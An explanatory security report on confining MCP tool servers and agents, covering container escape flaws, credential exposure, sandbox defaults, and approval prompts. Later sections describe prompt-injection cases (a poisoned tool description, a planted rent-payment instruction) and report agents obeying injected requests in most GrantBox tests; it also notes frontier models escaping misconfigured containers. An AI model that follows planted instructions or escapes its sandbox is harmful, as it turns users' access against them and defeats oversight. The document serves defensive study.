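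Running as root often does little harm by itself. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of software published with research papers, uses a web crawler to show when it becomes serious. The crawler's container ran as root and had write access to a folder on the host. If a malicious web page exploited a browser bug, the attacker's code would have root's powers inside the container and a possible route to the host through that folder. A tool server that fetches web pages or opens other people's documents faces a similar risk.

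A rule against running containers as root can also fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46680* (2026) describes a flaw in containerd, a program that manages containers for Docker and Kubernetes. Because containerd misread certain account settings in an image, a crafted image could run as root on a system that prohibited it. Versions 1.7.32, 2.0.9, 2.2.4 and 2.3.1 fix the flaw.

The control socket is a file through which other programs send commands to the engine. Someone who wants an agent to manage containers might mount it in a tool server's container. Y-Security's *Docker Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of guidance from the security organisation OWASP, equates access to the socket with unrestricted root access to the host and says that mounting it read-only is not a solution. For a server whose job is to manage containers, this access is part of N, the privileges its task needs, so putting the server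 in a container does little to protect the host. It is safer to give the server a separate engine inside a virtual machine that holds nothing valuable.

The risk of letting a container share the host's network is easy to underestimate. Developers often run databases and test services without passwords because these accept connections only from the same machine. A container with its own network normally cannot reach them, but one that shares the host's network can.

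Tool servers add a further problem because users often copy the launch settings from the server's own instructions. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that a malicious provider can write settings that start a container with the machine's whole disk mounted. A user who recognises the name of the container software may assume the server is confined. The paper also reports that many non-malicious servers have serious problems in their launch settings, but it gives no count.

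The nearest available figure comes from a Docker analysis, cited in *MCP-38*, in which 33% of tools allowed unrestricted network access. Any local server started normally has such access, so the analysis must have measured something narrower, perhaps tools that will contact any address they are given. The figure does not show how many containers lack network limits. Bühler and colleagues estimate that about one in six popular servers could do without outgoing connections altogether.

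A benchmark published in March 2026 found that frontier AI models can get out of containers with common misconfigurations.

### Credentials that make escape unnecessary

Suppose a tool server runs in a container with no flaws and no mounted folders, but its environment contains a key that can delete a company's cloud databases. An attacker who gains control of the server can use the key to send a deletion request to the cloud provider. The request leaves through a network connection that the server needs for its normal work, and the provider accepts it because the key is valid. The attacker doesn't need to escape the container, since the databases aren't on the host machine.

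Restricted, the strictest Kubernetes security level, forbids folders from the host machine but allows "secret" volumes, which deliver passwords and keys to a container. It also doesn't limit outgoing connections. A container can therefore meet every requirement and still have an administrator's key and unrestricted internet access. These omissions are reasonable because the rules are meant to protect the host machine from the container. But an operator who calls a tool server "restricted" because it meets these rules has not limited what it can do elsewhere.

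Credentials can also reach a container without anyone mounting them. Cloud providers run internal services that issue temporary credentials to programs on their machines, and *MCP-38* lists access to these services as a danger of unrestricted networking. It recommends allowing only listed addresses and placing tool servers in a separate part of the network.

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs AI agents in isolated environments, can keep login tokens on the host machine, hidden from the agent. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* reproduces the record of a flaw that broke this protection. When a user completed an OAuth login, the product could return the real access and refresh tokens to the sandbox. Code inside could then have obtained them even with the sandbox's other limits working as intended.

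Images can contain secrets too. Dahlmanns and Decker (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, examined 337,171 images from Docker's public registry and 8,076 private ones, and found secrets in 8.5% of them. They identified 52,107 private keys, which computers use to prove their identity, and 3,158 API secrets. They also found 275,269 internet hosts that authenticated themselves with a leaked key.

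The study appeared more than a year before MCP, so it did not measure how many tool server images contain secrets. It also found far fewer API keys, which most tool servers use, than private keys, at a ratio of about one to 16. A secret left in an image puts the publisher at risk because everyone who downloads the image receives it, whereas mounting a credential gives the server the user's own secret.

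### One tool server in four set-ups

A server that reads a software project and opens tickets in a project tracker needs to read one folder, contact one address and use one credential. Suppose the developer runs it on a Linux laptop and has given it a credential that can also delete tickets. "Subverted" here means that an attacker controls the server's process, either because the server's code is malicious or because the attacker has exploited a flaw in it.

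In the second set-up, the container can write to the home folder but otherwise has the default settings. In the fourth, the virtual machine holds a copy of the project and has an ordinary internet connection. Its token has the same permissions as the key but lasts 15 minutes, and a program outside the virtual machine renews it. None of the set-ups has an unpatched escape flaw.

| What a subverted server reaches | No container | Container with the home folder mounted | Container with one read-only folder and a network allow-list | Virtual machine with a short-lived token |
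|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the user can open, often to change or delete | The whole home folder, to read, change or delete | The project folder, to read | The copy of the project |
| Network | The internet, the company network and services on the laptop | The internet and usually the company network | The tracker | The internet and usually the company network |
| Credentials | The tracker key and any others in the user's files | The tracker key and any others in the home folder | The tracker key | A token for the tracker |
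| Other programs on the laptop | Can start them and interfere with them | Cannot see them, but can change their settings in the home folder | None | None |
| Tickets | Can create and delete them | Can create and delete them | Can create and delete them | Can create and delete them |
| Kernel | The laptop's | The laptop's | The laptop's | Its own |

Although the second set-up uses a container, it is much closer to the first than one might expect. The container hides system files and running programs, but a developer's most valuable files and the keys to other machines are usually in the home folder. If the server changes the settings of a program outside the container, the effects can outlast the container.

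Most of the improvement comes with the third set-up, which uses the same kind of container. The server can no longer read other projects, find other keys or contact the company's databases. It can still copy source code into a ticket, where an attacker with access to the tracker could read it, because the tracker is an allowed address and the allow-list doesn't restrict which data is sent there.

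A virtual machine protects better against kernel flaws, but the one in the table has wider network access than the third set-up, so a compromised server could send the project to any address. The token's short life helps only after the attacker has lost control of the server, because until then each renewal gives the attacker a new token. Combining the virtual machine with the allow-list, and limiting the token to creating tickets, would remove most of the remaining access.

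The "Tickets" row is the same in every column because none of the four set-ups changes what the credential permits. The other rows also matter little when a subverted agent calls a version of the server that works as intended, because the agent can read the project and open tickets equally well in all four set-ups.

The table also holds only if software enforces its settings correctly, and Docker Sandboxes has not always done so. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), a folder that an operator attached as read-only remained writable by another route. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a network allow-list that covered web traffic but not DNS, the system that looks up internet names, so the product forwarded lookups its policy should have blocked.

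Two more serious flaws followed in September 2026. One let a malicious sandbox on a Mac follow a link out of the shared folder and read or change the user's other files. CESNET's *Docker opravuje kritickou a vysoce závažnou zranitelnost v produktu Docker Sandboxes* reports that the sandbox might also have been able to run code on the host. The other flaw gave a sandbox access to private communication channels between programs on the host. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) lists version 0.42.0 as the fix. Users who could not update were advised to let the sandbox work on a clone and to avoid adding writable folders from the host, which is close to the fourth set-up.

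### Published escape flaws

A container escape gives a process host access that the container was meant to deny. Flaws that allow escapes occur in the kernel and in each layer of software that sets up containers.

Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three such flaws in runc, the program that Docker and Kubernetes normally use to start containers. Karp (2026) announced patches for five flaws in containerd, one of which could let an image run commands on the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors, had two flaws in 2025, the earlier described in Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* and the later in Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). Docker (2026) explains how containers were exposed to Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux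 kernel.

| Product | Cause | Reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, February 2025 | The toolkit checked a file and used it later, when it might have changed | A crafted image could access the host's files | 1.17.4 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, July 2025 | The toolkit did not restrict environment variables before starting a helper program | Code could run on the host with elevated privileges | 1.17.8 |
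| Docker Desktop, August 2025 | A container could reach the engine even without its control socket | A malicious container could start others and might reach the user's files | 4.44.3 |
| runc, November 2025 (three flaws) | runc did not properly check certain special files while setting up a container | An untrusted image or build file could take over the host | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| Linux kernel (Copy Fail), April 2026 | A fault in the kernel's cryptography code | A container could alter files as the host and other containers saw them | A patched kernel; Docker Engine 29.4.3 reduces exposure |
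| containerd, June 2026 | containerd copied labels from an image without checking them | Commands could run on the host through some plugins | 1.7.33, 2.0.10, 2.1.9, 2.2.5 and 2.3.2 |

Most of these flaws require the attacker to supply an image or already control code in a container. CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, considers the risk from the runc flaws much lower for organisations that run only images they have checked (*runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview*, 2025). People who install tool servers from a public registry often do the opposite, running strangers' images on machines that hold their own files.

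Safer settings would have blocked some of the escapes before a patch existed. Sarai writes that two of the runc flaws fail if the container runs as an ordinary user, or if user namespaces map the container's root user to an ordinary account on the host. Rootless mode blocks most of the harm from the third. AppArmor and SELinux give less protection, because the third flaw can bypass their rules.

Docker has supported user namespaces for years but leaves them off by default. According to Sarai, the developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and do not treat escapes from them as security flaws. Docker calls its containers "by default, quite secure", especially when their processes do not run as root. The runc flaws favour LXC's position. They also support Docker's caveat about root, which matters because containers run as root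 unless the image or the user specifies another account.

Some of the flaws affect few tool servers. A weather server, for example, does not need a graphics processor, so it does not need the NVIDIA toolkit, although TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the July flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. The dangerous containerd flaw is in the component that serves Kubernetes, so it concerns company servers more than laptops. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41579* describes another runc flaw that let an image delete or create a few specific files on the host, but the way Docker prepares images prevented this.

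Copy Fail affected a much larger group. It was present in kernels going back to 2017, and code in a container with Docker's default settings could exploit it. Docker's first attempt to block the vulnerable feature also broke networking for many 32-bit programs, so Docker replaced it with narrower rules. Wiz's *CVE-2026-31431* reports that attackers were using the flaw by 1 May 2026, two days after its disclosure, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as exploited that day. CISA gave federal agencies until 15 May to fix it, but according to Docker, Ubuntu still had no patched kernel on 27 May.

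Attackers can also use old flaws. iThome's *容器逃逸*, a collection of news on container escapes, includes a June 2026 CISA warning that attackers were exploiting a kernel flaw published four years earlier. It also includes a report that NVIDIA's first fix for a 2024 flaw in its toolkit was incomplete.

AI models now help find such problems. Karp credits Anthropic researchers working with Claude, and a Google team using Gemini, among those who independently found three of the five containerd flaws. About nine people or teams reported one of the three. An attacker could probably also find a flaw that so many defenders found, so a container's protection increasingly depends on how quickly its owner installs updates.

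An advisory shows that certain versions allow a container escape, but not how many machines still run those versions or how often a malicious tool server has used the flaw. For an operator with up-to-date software, a mounted home folder is the more certain problem, because a compromised server can access the files in it without exploiting any flaw.

### gVisor and small virtual machines

Stronger forms of isolation reduce how much of the host's kernel a program can reach. gVisor places a second kernel between the container and the host. *Day 13｜防禦逃逸（下）* (飛飛, 2026) describes it as a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. gVisor handles most of the container's requests itself and makes a smaller set of requests to the host's kernel. Firecracker instead creates a microVM, a small virtual machine with few simulated devices and its own copy of Linux.

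| | What it shares with the host machine | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The kernel | Little extra memory or delay |
| gVisor | A smaller part of the kernel, through gVisor's own | Slower file and network operations, and some programs that do not work |
| Firecracker microVM | The hardware, and the host software that provides its disk and network | Memory for a second kernel, some start-up time, and a machine that supports virtualization |

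One of the seven escape methods covered in an online course does not depend on the shared kernel, although 飛飛 argues that all seven do. It uses the engine's control socket, and the engine accepts commands through that socket whichever kernel the container uses. But a separate kernel does make some other settings less dangerous. Kubernetes notes that restrictions on administrator powers matter less when a program has no direct access to the host's kernel. It recommends no single profile for all such sandboxes, because their protection depends on how each one works.

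A microVM still relies on the host's kernel for some tasks, such as handling network packets. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes how Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the PwnEscape flaw during a challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company that runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM. The microVM worked correctly, but the host's kernel mishandled certain packets that came out of it.

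On Vercel's live service, code inside a microVM could read small pieces of the host's memory. Yibelo also crashed a host and ran code on it as administrator, but only on test machines set up to match Vercel's. Vercel reported that nobody in the challenge had read a customer's files or secrets, and there were no known attacks. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The fix adds a check to the kernel's networking code, and its author describes it as one additional layer of defence.

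A microVM is still a stronger barrier than an ordinary container, because PwnEscape required a flaw in a particular part of the host's kernel, whereas code in an ordinary container can send requests to far more of it. That added protection can easily make a microVM worthwhile for an operator who, like Vercel, runs code from many strangers on one machine.

The extra delay probably matters little for most tool servers. Nearly all tools in official servers pass requests to an online service, so they spend much of their time waiting for a reply. Setting up the boundary takes more work, because someone has to decide which files to copy into the virtual machine, how the server will receive its credential and which addresses it may contact. Those decisions also determine most of what a subverted server can reach in an ordinary container.

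## Specifications and product documents: what platforms restrict by default

If nobody chooses which folders, network addresses and credentials a tool server can use, the server gets whatever access the client application gives it by default. The MCP specification sets rules for client applications and servers, and product documentation describes each application's defaults.

The specification marks requirements with "MUST" and recommendations with "SHOULD". A developer with a good reason can choose not to follow a recommendation and still comply. Most of the rules that would limit a local server are recommendations.

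### Authorization rules up to July 2026

The Model Context Protocol had no login mechanism when Anthropic published it in November 2024. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) dates the first OAuth support to March 2025. That revision included an example in which the tool server also handled logins (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The June revision set out rules that still apply: authorization is optional, remote servers that support it should follow the specification's rules, and local servers should instead take their credentials from the environment (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

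The Model Context Protocol kept authorization optional in its revisions of November 2025 and 28 July 2026. An operator can therefore comply with the specification while running a remote server that anyone can use. Zhou and colleagues found that about 41% of live servers exposed their tools without authentication.

Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the July revision the largest since the protocol's launch, but most of the changes concern how messages travel. Descope, which sells login software, says authorization stays mostly the same, with additions that formalize what mature systems already did.

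One addition guards against dishonest authorization servers, the services that handle login. A client application may deal with many of them, and an attacker who runs one can try to obtain a login code that an honest one issued. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the application to compare the issuer's name in the reply, if there is one, with the name it recorded before opening the browser. However, authorization servers are encouraged but not required to include their name. If the name is missing and the server has not advertised that it sends one, the application proceeds, so the check does not protect users of servers that omit their name. The project expects to make the name mandatory in a later revision.

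The revision also deprecates the automatic registration of client applications, which Zhou and colleagues found was often misconfigured. It replaces registration with a document that the application's developer publishes at a web address. An attacker can publish such a document too, but the login page can show the attacker's domain. According to Model Context Protocol guidance, the document cannot prove which program on a user's machine is waiting for the login code, so malicious local software could still pose as a well-known application. The old method remains available for compatibility, and the project waits at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature.

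The protocol has also dropped sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, now issues an identifier and receives it back with later requests. Under the guidance, servers must not treat this identifier as proof of the caller's identity, and servers that implement authorization must verify every request. Following these rules avoids the caller identity confusion that Huang, Dai and colleagues described.

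When an operation needs more access, a server can ask for only the scopes the operation requires or include related ones that often go together. The guidance recommends including the related scopes because users then see fewer consent requests, though this weakens least privilege somewhat.

If a server doesn't specify any scopes, the fallback is to request every published scope. The guidance describes this as "following the principle of least privilege" because the user and the authorization server can decide what to grant. That description is accurate only if one of them removes the unnecessary scopes.

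### Rules for local servers

The authorization rules do not limit what a local server can open on the user's machine. The security guidance covers this with one requirement and several recommendations for client applications.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Show the full launch command and get the user's approval before a one-click installation | Required |
| Warn that the server has the same privileges as the client application | Recommended |
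| Start the server in a sandbox with minimal default privileges | Recommended |
| Restrict its access to files, the network and other resources | Recommended |
| Let the user grant further access, such as one folder | Recommended |

The requirement does not apply when a user pastes a command into a configuration file. A launch command also names a program without showing what it can access, so a user would see the same kind of command for a weather server that reads only its own files and for one that searches the home folder.

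The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can run any code "by virtue of being run", and that the channel connecting it to the client application "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing those limits.

The July revision also deprecates Roots, a feature that lets a client application tell a server which folders to work in. Deprecating it doesn't reduce protection against a malicious server, because the operating system never enforced the list. Model Context Protocol's suggested replacement is to name the folders in tool calls or in the server's configuration.

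The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) quotes the MCP project's statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Only the client application, the operating system or the person who starts the server can restrict the server process.

### Claude Code

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses the agent's shell commands can reach. The user opens it with a command and chooses a mode. The sandbox does not cover tool servers, and Anthropic lists local MCP servers among the processes that "run with your full access".

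Suppose a user blocks the agent's commands from reading the folder that holds login keys. A shell command that tries to open a key now fails. But if the user has also connected a file server with access to the home folder, the agent can request the same key through that server. The agent's reach is the union of everything it can act through:

R = R(commands) ∪ R(built-in tools) ∪ R(tool servers)

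Restricting the commands therefore leaves the other two terms as they were.

Claude Code also has permission rules, which allow a call, deny it or make the application ask the user. According to the University of Vermont's guide for staff and students, these rules apply to MCP calls as well as built-in tools. A rule that denies the file server's reading tool would stop the request for the key, but it would not stop a malicious server from opening the file on its own, because the rule applies only to calls and not to the server's process.

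| Control | Shell commands | Built-in file tools | Local tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Yes | Yes | Calls only |
| Built-in sandbox | Yes | No | No |
| Whole application in a container, virtual machine or sandbox runtime | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic advises users who want everything behind one boundary to run the whole Claude Code process in a container or in its sandbox runtime, an open-source program that applies the built-in sandbox's operating system limits to any process. The built-in sandbox does not work on native Windows, so users there need a container, a virtual machine or the Linux environment WSL2.

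A boundary around the whole application has to allow everything that any part of the application needs, so a weather server inside it can still read the project that the agent is editing. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* mentions that the sandbox runtime can also wrap individual MCP servers, each with its own list of folders and network hosts. This is closer to least privilege, but the user has to set it up for each server.

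Neither arrangement removes the keys that a local server inherits from Claude Code's shell environment by default.

### OpenAI Codex and other applications

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets users control each tool on a server separately. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a server may offer only its "read" and "search" tools, and Codex asks before using "read" but not "search". When a plugin includes its own server, the user cannot change the command that starts it but can turn the server off or restrict its tools.

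Codex also has a sandbox, and OpenAI documents settings for how strict it is and which folders the agent can write to. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a list of allowed domains takes effect only when both network access and the filtering proxy are on. If network access is on and the proxy is off, outgoing connections are unrestricted, even if the user has written such a list.

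Codex's settings for individual tools control which calls go ahead, but they do not guarantee that a server's process starts inside the sandbox. Claude Code, for example, has a sandbox that does not cover its tool servers. A user who relies on the sandbox to contain a server should test it with a harmless file outside the permitted folders, or run Codex and its servers together in a container.

OpenAI's staff use Codex under stricter settings than those required of all users. The internal configuration OpenAI describes forces Codex to stay in the sandbox, allows expected network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

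In November 2025, Errico and colleagues found that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar products ran local servers without a sandbox by default, with access to the user's files, environment variables and network. A user can change the launch command to run the server in a container, but Docker's default settings still allow internet access.

### How applications ask for approval

The protocol does not prescribe how a client application should involve its user before a tool runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examines how developers handle this in 1,723 open-source client applications. The researchers ran 46 searches on GitHub, dropped projects with fewer than ten stars and used GPT-5 to pick out the client applications. They then used GPT-5 mini to look for human controls in up to 20 relevant files from each project. Its labels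 were 96.5% accurate in a random sample of 30 projects that the researchers checked by hand.

| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Logs at least some tool activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user choose in advance which servers or tools are active | 77.2% |
| Blocks a tool call until the user approves it | 37.2% |
| Has neither an advance choice nor an approval step | 20.0% |

NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and only records it. ChatMCP opens a dialog that the user must answer before the tool runs. Most commonly, in 40% of the applications, the user chooses in advance which servers to enable, and the application logs tool calls but doesn't ask for approval before running them. In these applications, once the user has enabled a server that can delete files, the model can delete them without further approval.

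These percentages are shares of projects, not users, so an application with ten stars counts as much as one with thousands. The sample does not include closed-source products such as Claude Desktop. About 31% of it is developer tools and infrastructure, some of which may have no user present to ask.

The 37.2% also counts applications that have an approval step, even if it rarely appears. One of them, 5ire, stops prompting for a tool once the user permanently approves it. The figure could be too low, though, because GPT-5 mini may have missed approval steps outside the 20 files it read.

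### Approval when requests are frequent

Approval depends on the user's attention, and frequent requests wear it down. Suppose a user recognises and rejects nine harmful requests out of ten. If a subverted agent tries five times, the chance that at least one request gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

assuming that the user judges each request independently. If a day of routine prompts has reduced the user's success rate to one in two, the chance rises to 97%. Nearly all requests are harmless, so a user who approves everything is nearly always right and gets little warning that the habit is dangerous.

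Developers have responded by asking users for approval less often. OpenAI's internal configuration sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer, which lets routine work continue and stops riskier actions, though it can make mistakes, as users can. Anthropic presents its sandbox as a way to run shell commands safely without approval prompts.

A user's earlier approval may also cover behaviour that a server adds later. The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain capabilities or access to more data without a new request for consent. Errico and colleagues write that almost all client applications enable new tools automatically when a server adds them. GitHub's official server offered more than 90 tools at the time, including some that delete files.

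Approval prompts and sandboxes protect against different failures. An approval prompt can show the tool's name and arguments, but not what the server's process does with its access, and a malicious server can act as soon as it starts. Approval prompts are more useful when a compromised agent calls a legitimate server, because the request may show the harmful detail, such as an unfamiliar email recipient, while a sandbox around the mail server would let the message through.

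### The dispute over starting local servers

The official MCP libraries include a function that starts a local server by running a command. It runs any command it receives, even one that does not start a tool server. This is safe enough when the user chose the command, but dangerous if an application, such as a website for building agents, lets a stranger supply it.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" and a design decision rather than a coding error. The company ran commands on six live platforms and lists ten affected products. It asked Anthropic to change the official libraries so that they start only commands on an approved list, or only servers declared in a manifest.

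Anthropic declined. According to OX Security, Anthropic considers the launch method a secure default and expects developers to check the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only on-record comment is the word "expected" and that the company issued no public statement of its own. The MCP project gives the fullest official reasoning in its security policy, which states that a client application that starts a server has chosen to run the server's code, and that the library does not defend either program against the other.

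OX Security can argue that so many teams made the same mistake because the function is too easy to misuse. Fixing a library protects every application that updates it, while fixing applications one at a time misses those whose developers do not respond. OX Security's list marks only three of the ten products as patched, although SecurityWeek reports more than ten patched vulnerabilities. Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of client applications use an official library, so a change to those libraries would also have wide reach.

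In Anthropic's favour, a function for starting programs has to be able to do so, and only the application can distinguish its user's commands from a stranger's. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises a reply by the security company ARMO, which argues that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing an npm package. The three patched products also show that developers can correct the problem in their own code.

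A list of approved commands might not help much either, because common launchers can download and run almost any package. OX Security reports a flaw in a product called Upsonic that lets an attacker get around such a list.

Anthropic has the better case on where most of these flaws lie, because the dangerous step is accepting a command from someone who should not be able to choose it. OX Security is right that a safer library would prevent some of them, but neither of its proposals would limit a server once it has started. An approved server would still run with the user's full access. Approval may also mean little if it rests on a registry listing, since OX Security got a malicious test entry into nine of eleven registries.

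OX Security's figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances also exaggerate the exposure. Patch Day Alert notes that automated builds and mirrors inflate download counts, and an application that never accepts commands from strangers is not exposed in this way even if it uses the library. The company calls Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but only Windsurf could be exploited without user action.

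### Why defaults matter more than advice

OX Security and the MCP guidance both recommend sandboxing. Errico and colleagues went further in November 2025, writing that all tool servers must run in containers or virtual machines. They advise making files read-only except in chosen folders, limiting network access to a list of permitted addresses, and blocking access to the host machine's credentials and environment variables. A user can still follow MCP's instruction that local servers take credentials from the environment by passing one named variable into the container and leaving out the rest.

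Errico, Ngiam and Sojan work for companies that sell products in this area. The NSA, which sells no such products, gives similar advice. It recommends using the operating system to isolate each tool, denying servers access to files and internal networks they do not need, and sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy.

Advice has to reach everyone who installs a server, and each of them has to apply it to every server. The median organisation in Pluto Security's data had 288 distinct servers. The much smaller number of teams that develop client applications can instead set a restrictive default, which protects even people who never read the advice. Users also rarely notice excess access, so they have little reason to look for a stricter setting.

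Developers of client applications have a practical reason to hesitate to block network and file access by default. By AgentBound's estimates, most popular servers need both the network and some files, so this default would break most of them, and many users would probably turn the sandbox off. A workable default has to give each server the access it needs from the start and let the user add more, so someone has to record those needs correctly. A language model can draft the record, as in AgentBound, but people would still have to correct many of the drafts.

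## Experiments that confine tool servers or test how agents use privileges

AgentBound's manifests list the kinds of access that a tool server needs. Bühler and colleagues also built the software that enforces the manifests. It starts every server with no access and adds only what the manifest and the user allow. Their tests, and later experiments with other systems, measure which harms such limits prevent and how much useful work they block.

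### How AgentBound confines a server

Take the agent that writes documentation for source code with a file server and a web server. AgentBound confines the two servers as follows:

1. Each server comes with a manifest. The file server's manifest declares reading and writing files, and the web server's declares outgoing network access. Neither names a folder or an address.
2. When the user first runs the agent, dialogs ask for the details. The user lets the file server read the code folder and write the README file, and lets the web server contact one documentation site.
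3. AgentBound compares these permissions with the manifests. If the agent requests a kind of access that a manifest does not list, such as environment variables, AgentBound stops the run.
4. Each server starts in its own Docker container, with only the approved files mounted and only the approved variables set. Firewall rules block all other network addresses.

A developer can list fixed details in the manifest, such as the address of the one service a server uses. The user must consent each time to details that change from run to run, such as the project folder.

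Suppose an attacker poisons a tool description with instructions to empty every source file the agent reads and send the contents to an outside website. The agent may follow them, but the file server cannot change the source files and the web server cannot reach that website. The README is still at risk because the task requires writing to it. The agent could also include source code in a request to the documentation site, whose operator could then read it.

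AgentBound's network limits have two gaps. It looks up the IP addresses of approved sites when the container starts, then allows connections to those addresses. Many websites share IP addresses through large hosting companies, so a rule for one site may also admit others. AgentBound also installs the server's package before it applies the firewall rules, so code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access.

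### What the confinement stopped

Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that tries to steal one of the user's login keys and ran it three ways. Without confinement, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. Under full confinement, it could not read the key.

The researchers then tested AgentBound on two public collections, with 14 malicious or vulnerable servers in total. AgentBound stopped two of the four servers in the smaller collection.

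| Server | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Sends requests to an address other than Google's | Stopped, because the address was not approved |
| Weather | Also switches to another address | Stopped for the same reason |
| Time | Its tool description tells the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server | Missed, because the transfer used a permitted tool and service |
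| WeChat | A flaw lets a caller alter its database queries | Missed, because the server needs the database |

By the researchers' count, AgentBound stopped nine of the attacks in the two collections. The nine appear to include a server that combines several attacks, but AgentBound blocked only some of them. The attacks it missed either stayed within the granted permissions or only influenced the model's text.

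The paper concludes that AgentBound prevents all attacks on system resources that exceed the granted permissions. This is close to true by definition, since a working container blocks whatever its rules exclude. The share of attacks stopped, nine of 14, depends on which attacks the makers of the collections included. The researchers also wrote the manifests for the larger collection by hand, and a tester approved the permissions, whereas ordinary users might approve broader ones.

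Confinement did not slow the servers much. It added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to their startup time, depending on the server and the machine. After startup, an operation such as reading a file took, on average, 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. These figures exclude the time to download and install a server's package, which may be much longer.

### Misuse of access that the task needs

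A sandbox limits what a server can reach, but not what an agent does with the remaining access. In the table's time server example, the server never tried to leave its container, and the harm came from a payment server that was working as intended.

The tightest container for a mail server lets it contact only one address, the user's mail provider, with one credential. A reply to a colleague and a message that forwards the whole inbox to a stranger both go to that address with that credential. The firewall cannot block one and allow the other, because the recipient's name is inside the message, which the connection normally encrypts.

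A database server has the same problem. A query for one customer's order uses the same connection and database as a query for every customer's address. A read-only account does not protect confidential records, because it can still read them.

A harmful tool call can differ from the needed one in only a few values. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test task in which a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which requires changing a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to change a different standing order so that the money goes to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that permits the tool permits both.

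### GrantBox and injected requests

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tested how often agents misuse access when nothing limits their calls. They built a test system called GrantBox and connected it to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools. The servers manage cloud systems, email, notes, travel bookings, files and code, among other things.

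A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 harmful ones, each with a plausible reason. The researchers paired every ordinary request with five randomly chosen harmful ones, making 500 cases, and GrantBox inserted the harmful request while the agent was working. They tested four models on all 500 cases in each of two modes. In ReAct mode the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, and in Plan-and-Execute mode it writes a full plan before it starts.

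| Model | Attack success, ReAct | Attack success, Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average was 84.8%. Making a plan in advance helped three of the four models, probably because an injected request stands out more against a plan. Models handled requests to destroy data or disrupt cloud systems more cautiously, often requesting confirmation. Minor sabotage, such as marking unfinished tasks as done, usually had the highest success rate.

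All ten servers ran in a container during these tests to protect the researchers' machines and make damage easy to undo, not to defend against the injected requests. The high success rate still illustrates the limits of containers, because the servers kept access to the cloud accounts and mailboxes they needed to work.

The 84.8% is not the chance that an attack succeeds in ordinary use. GrantBox gave the harmful text directly to the agent, whereas a real attacker first has to get the agent to read it. The researchers added no defences, and the paper does not explain how they decided that an attack had succeeded. Developers have since released newer models.

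### Results with newer models

Later models resist planted instructions much better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, shows that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. No attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. These tests differ from GrantBox, so the gap between GrantBox's 84.8% and the 2.0% here does not measure progress.

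Attack success rates can differ widely between environments, even for one model. VentureBeat describes tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in which an attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, nearly all attacks would have succeeded within 200 attempts, so some tasks or attacks must be much harder than others.

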